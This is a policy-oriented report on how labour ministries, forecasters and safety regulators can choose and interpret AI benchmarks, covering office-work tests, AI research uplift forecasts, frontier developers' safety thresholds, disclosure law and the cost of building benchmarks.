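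AI laboratories also adopt AI early because they make it. Their staff can use models before release and know how to get good results from them, while an insurer may spend a year approving a new system. Part of research's lead over office work therefore reflects how quickly organisations change, not which work suits AI better, so office work could catch up even if the models did not improve.

Hiring is the only measure so far that fits the order Erdil and Barnett predicted. Anthropic has increased its staff more than fivefold, while most of the customers it interviewed have hired fewer people because of AI. But Anthropic's revenue grew far faster than its workforce, and its customers may have cut back most on programmers. The evidence for Erdil and Barnett's prediction would be much stronger if employment in accounting, sales and administration fell across many firms while AI laboratories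 were still competing for researchers.

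## Choosing a benchmark for a decision

A labour ministry has to plan training courses, and a regulator has to write safety rules, before anyone knows whether Erdil and Barnett's prediction was right. Both can still use benchmarks well if they choose them based on the decision they face rather than whichever score is in the news.

### From the decision to the test

Suppose a labour ministry is deciding whether to pay to retrain 5,000 accounts clerks. The decision depends on how many clerks employers will want in about three years, when the first trainees finish. No benchmark measures that demand. A benchmark can only help the ministry estimate one factor in it, the share of a clerk's tasks that AI can do well enough for a firm to hand over.

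Before looking at any results, the ministry should write down which score would change its plan. It might decide to fund the courses if accountants accept more than half of the AI's work on a sample of clerks' tasks. If no plausible score would change the plan, the test isn't worth paying for. Agreeing on this early also helps because people can draw opposite conclusions from the same result. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters (people whose past predictions were unusually accurate). METR ran it partly to find out where participants disagree about what scores in AI research imply.

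The next thing to check is how many tasks the benchmark has for each occupation. GDPval's public set has five, so each task is worth 20 percentage points of an occupation's score. Even with 30 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 50% could easily score anywhere from 32% to 68%.

The test should also resemble the work. A clerk has to find out why an invoice doesn't match an order, so a test that supplies a full brief and only the right files will overstate what AI can do. It is just as important that the grading suit how the work will be checked. Requiring AI to meet every one of 50 criteria is too strict if a colleague will check the work. A win-or-tie rate is too lenient for payments that nobody will check.

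Scores also need room to rise for as long as the ministry wants to watch them. If GDPval scores kept rising as fast as in the benchmark's first five months, the top score would go from 74% to about 98% within a year, and the ministry would learn little from the benchmark for the rest of the three years.

Finally, the ministry should pair the test with a field measure, such as job advertisements for clerks or invoices processed per clerk. It could also track how many workers use AI for whole tasks. Polling by Epoch AI found that people who use AI for work still mostly use it for only part of a task, and Epoch AI expects more labour-market disruption if that changes.

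### A labour ministry planning retraining

Tests of ordinary work suit this ministry better than tests of AI research. The research tests mainly give it a reason to keep its plans flexible, since faster AI research could raise scores on office work above their trend.

Benchmarks of office work probably give a year or more of warning before layoffs, but less before hiring falls. Fourteen months after the best model on GDPval came close to matching professionals, most of the customers Anthropic interviewed had hired less because of AI, but very few had laid anyone off.

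The share of new hires with little experience is therefore a better early sign than layoffs. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, a late 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, puts this share at 7% at the top 15 technology companies, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. Some forecasters attributed the drop to AI and others to the economy. A ministry could partly separate the two effects by comparing occupations where AI scores well with those where it scores badly.

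Testing only the job people are leaving might be the most serious mistake. If the ministry retrains accounts clerks as junior programmers or data analysts, it could move them into work that AI takes over sooner. It should run the same checks on the jobs its courses lead to.

### A forecaster of revenue or growth

AI companies earn money from work that customers will pay for, so a revenue forecaster should also start with ordinary work and report results for software work separately. One of Epoch AI's researchers guesses that fast, reliable computer use will bring the next increase in adoption, because many people still use AI only through chat. If he is right, a jump in scores for operating office software would be a better sign of revenue growth than a record score in mathematics.

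A general index may work almost as well. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, finds that the leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), or about 17% per point. The index has recently risen by about 15 points a year, but the group expects revenue growth to slow to five- to sevenfold a year. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for its customers. Because revenue and the index both rise over time, they can seem more closely linked than they are.

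Economic growth is much harder to forecast from benchmarks. Large gains on tasks may add little output if people still have to check and release the work, as happened with code on GitHub. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* therefore uses 12 economic indicators, including productivity, interest rates and electricity generation, rather than test scores.

For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019. It then simulates the values that would be normal today if the indicator had stayed around its 2010 level. A current value at or above the 80th percentile of the simulated values counts as mild evidence of an AI-driven takeoff, and one at or above the 95th counts as strong evidence. In June 2026, two indicators gave strong evidence, three gave mild evidence and seven were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff".

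With these cut-offs, two or three of the 12 indicators would give mild or strong evidence by chance, so five is less impressive than it sounds. The two strong results, for the share of income that goes to owners of capital and the share of software and R&D in firms' assets, also continue long upward trends that began before modern AI. The lab deliberately counts the persistence of such trends as evidence. Most people would expect a takeoff to raise growth in output and productivity, but growth in both was close to normal.

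The tracker is good for checking exaggerated claims but gives almost no warning, because the lab chose measures where the effects should eventually appear. A growth forecaster could use office benchmarks to decide which industries to watch, then look for changes in those industries' output per worker before they show up in national figures.

### A forecaster of AI timelines

Someone forecasting when AI will reach some advanced level needs to know how fast AI research is going, so benchmarks that use AI research tasks should serve them better than benchmarks that use ordinary work. But forecasters have had trouble finding a research benchmark that lasts.

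The AI Futures Project forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, which it defines as AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. At first the group based such dates on METR's time horizons. But it isn't clear how long a horizon an AI would need to qualify as an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters who disagree about whether the trend will speed up also get very different dates.

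The group now gives more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the simplest version of its model assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals:

months to go = T × log₂((U_later − 1) / (U_now − 1))

T is the doubling time in months, U_now is today's uplift and U_later is the uplift of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a doubling time of five months, an uplift of 2 today and 20 for an Automated Coder. The table shows what happens when one estimate changes and the others stay the same:

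| Estimates | Months until an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 |
| Uplift today is 4, as in Anthropic's staff survey | 13 |
| Uplift today is 1.04, the low end of METR's second trial | 44 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 |

The result depends most on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. The doubling time is also uncertain. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean, so part of the rise may come from the change in method. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months partly because colleagues he respects think uplift is growing more slowly than that survey data suggests.

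The group also forecasts from revenue, and finds it encouraging that all three methods give similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for each method and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The methods also share the rest of the model, including its assumptions about the growth of computing power. One of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, found the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 too confident and lowered it to 60%.

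Records of real work could replace some of the guesses about uplift. Epoch AI had AI judges estimate how long an engineer without AI would have needed to make the changes that 41 core contributors made to OpenAI's public Codex code. By these estimates, 8% of contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 yielded changes that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats such estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because people without AI would have built less or built something else. The trend in the estimates is more useful than their level, provided the judges' errors stay about the same.

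People who survey forecasters need questions with clear answers, so they often ask about benchmarks. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, as a sign of AI's potential to improve itself. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented under the article that the current set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. Progress was clearly faster than the experts expected, but a forecaster who moved a date for human-level AI by several years because of this result would be relying on very few problems.

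The next such question stayed useful for only a few weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked for forecasts of the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

The same survey defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by ordinary work. An AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050. Someone who expects it sooner may expect faster AI research, or may only be more optimistic about how far its gains will spread to other jobs. A test of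 AI research can provide evidence about the pace of research, but not about how far the gains will spread.

The clearest warning from research benchmarks may also come very late. Toner and colleagues expect little data on strategy and leadership, the hardest part of AI research, until shortly before full automation. They suggest watching how long AI takes to move from engineering to running experiments, and from there to proposing them. If each step takes half as long as the one before, a forecaster has some reason to expect the last step soon.

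### Setting a safety threshold

A regulator or company that sets a safety threshold usually has more to lose by missing a dangerous ability than by raising a false alarm. It needs to test for the specific ability and know which score is low enough to rule it out. Scores on office work are of little use for this.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how hard this is. In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, into two levels. One was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and the other was the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. The February 2026 version described doubling the rate of progress as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers asked whether this meant that researchers were twice as productive or that AI capabilities improved twice as fast, and in April Anthropic clarified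 that it meant the rate at which capabilities improved.

The gain in researchers' productivity could be much larger than the resulting gain in progress. In the earlier example, where the elasticity between thought and computing power is 0.7, researchers would have to become about 5.4 times as productive for progress to double. A model could therefore be below the threshold even if staff correctly reported a fourfold gain in a survey.

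A measured acceleration is not enough either, because it counts only if AI caused it. METR found a 1.9-fold acceleration in the scores of Anthropic's models, which is close to a doubling, but that comparison starts from a different period.

In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set somewhat different thresholds for AI's contribution to AI research. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reached the "High" level if its effect was equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The "Critical" level included making a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months in a row. Google DeepMind's framework set one threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress and another for AI that could fully replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold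 without crossing the other's.

As models improve, companies rely less on benchmarks for these decisions. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold, but said that this conclusion was getting harder to reach with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. In its report on the later Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged the model "not close to substituting" for its research staff. Such judgements cover things that no benchmark measures, but outsiders can't easily repeat them.

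A threshold defined by faster progress also gives no warning, because the acceleration has to happen before anyone can measure it. A safer approach would be to use benchmarks as an earlier trigger. For example, if an agent could choose and carry out a week-long research project about as well as a company's junior staff, the company would have to measure uplift properly and prepare its safeguards. A false alarm would take up some staff time but wouldn't delay a product.

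Testing before release might also miss abilities that a model acquires later. Epoch AI points out that such tests can't show the limits of what AI can do if it improves through repeated attempts at a task. To check for such improvement, Epoch AI has models play a long strategy board game many times. By August 2026, the models had improved little, if at all, with practice, so this doesn't seem to be a problem yet.

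### What the law asks developers to measure

Existing law adds little to what companies choose to publish about AI research. Toner and colleagues found in January 2026 that neither the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI nor SB 53, California's frontier AI transparency law, did much to reveal how far companies had automated that research. The EU's AI Act may not apply to models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU.

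A regulator could ask companies for much more than test scores. Toner and colleagues think one of the easiest indicators to collect is the gap between the best model a company uses internally and the best one it has released. If that gap grows, tests of public models become a worse guide to progress inside the company. They suggest that companies could give detailed information to the government and a general summary to the public.

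Strict disclosure rules could backfire, though. Some workshop participants with government experience said that companies already share information informally, and that a legal duty might give company lawyers more control over what is shared. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies and independent organisations start tracking automation and that governments support them. That may be a sensible first step while nobody is sure which indicators work, but it leaves the public dependent on companies that also use their reports to attract customers and investors.

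### One model and two conclusions

In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 with looser safeguards for approved users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports large gains over the previous version in operating computers and in long professional tasks. In AI research, it describes the model as "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" and says its effect on the pace of research is in line with existing trends. Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low, and METR's tests were consistent with that rating.

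A labour ministry should take this as a reason to review its plans sooner, because difficulty operating software has been one of the main obstacles to using AI in office work. The ministry could run a private test on clerks' tasks and check whether junior hiring is falling. It shouldn't assume that employers will need fewer clerks, because the scores don't show how long people spend checking the AI's work.

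A model getting better at office software is no reason for a safety regulator to demand stricter precautions against automated AI research. The regulator could reasonably leave that part of its rules unchanged and ask to see the evidence behind the company's rating. If both bodies used the ECI instead, they would see the same rise and might both overreact or both do nothing.

For other dangers, the regulator would reach a different conclusion. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and it kept safeguards against this in Fable 5.1. In a test of running influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored within the range of the company's second threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seems to be saturated and used simulated people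 as targets. A ministry can replace a saturated test, but a regulator has to decide what to do in the meantime, and the cautious choice is to assume the model has the ability until a better test rules it out.

Anthropic also has an interest in both favourable findings, because it benefits if customers believe the model is good at office work and regulators believe it is far from dangerous at AI research. METR's tests are a partial check on the AI research finding, but the ministry would need its own check on the office work finding.

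### Cost, lifespan and who pays

Good tests of either kind take a lot of time or money to run. Grading one model on GDPval takes about 2,000 hours of professional work, compared with about 140 hours on the Remote Labor Index. Testing open-ended research costs more per task. Kirgis and colleagues allowed $3,000 for each question, so 100 questions would cost up to $300,000, plus the cost of graphics processors and expert reviewers. A realistic test of AI research would also need experiments at the scale that leading companies use, which Epoch AI considers costly in some cases and impractical in others.

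Most benchmarks don't last long enough to spread these costs over many years. The host of an Epoch AI podcast says that most saturate within months and very good ones within a year or two, and that some cost millions of dollars to build. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, lasted about two years. Many of MirrorCode's early tasks were saturated before its release. A ministry that spends a year commissioning a benchmark could therefore receive one that AI has already mastered. It would learn that AI can do those tasks, but it couldn't use the benchmark to track further progress.

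Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking, recommends trying a few of the harder tasks on current models before building the rest. A ministry could do this in days with tasks from local employers. It could then add new tasks each year and keep some old ones so that scores can be compared from one year to the next.

Using the judges of an existing competition or exam also saves money. Epoch AI cites the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges graded AI's solutions by the same criteria as the contestants'. A ministry could enter AI anonymously in a bookkeeping qualification and compare it with human candidates at little extra cost, although exam questions are tidier than real accounts.

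Companies with a stake in the results make or help make many current tests, including GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and DAYJOB. Burnham suggests comparing spending on benchmarks with AI companies' revenue, and by that standard even a test costing several million dollars is cheap. Governments could charge developers a fee to fund an independent body that chooses the tasks and keeps most of them private. This would protect the tests better than publishing them, as long as the body replaced tasks often and let outside experts inspect the grading.
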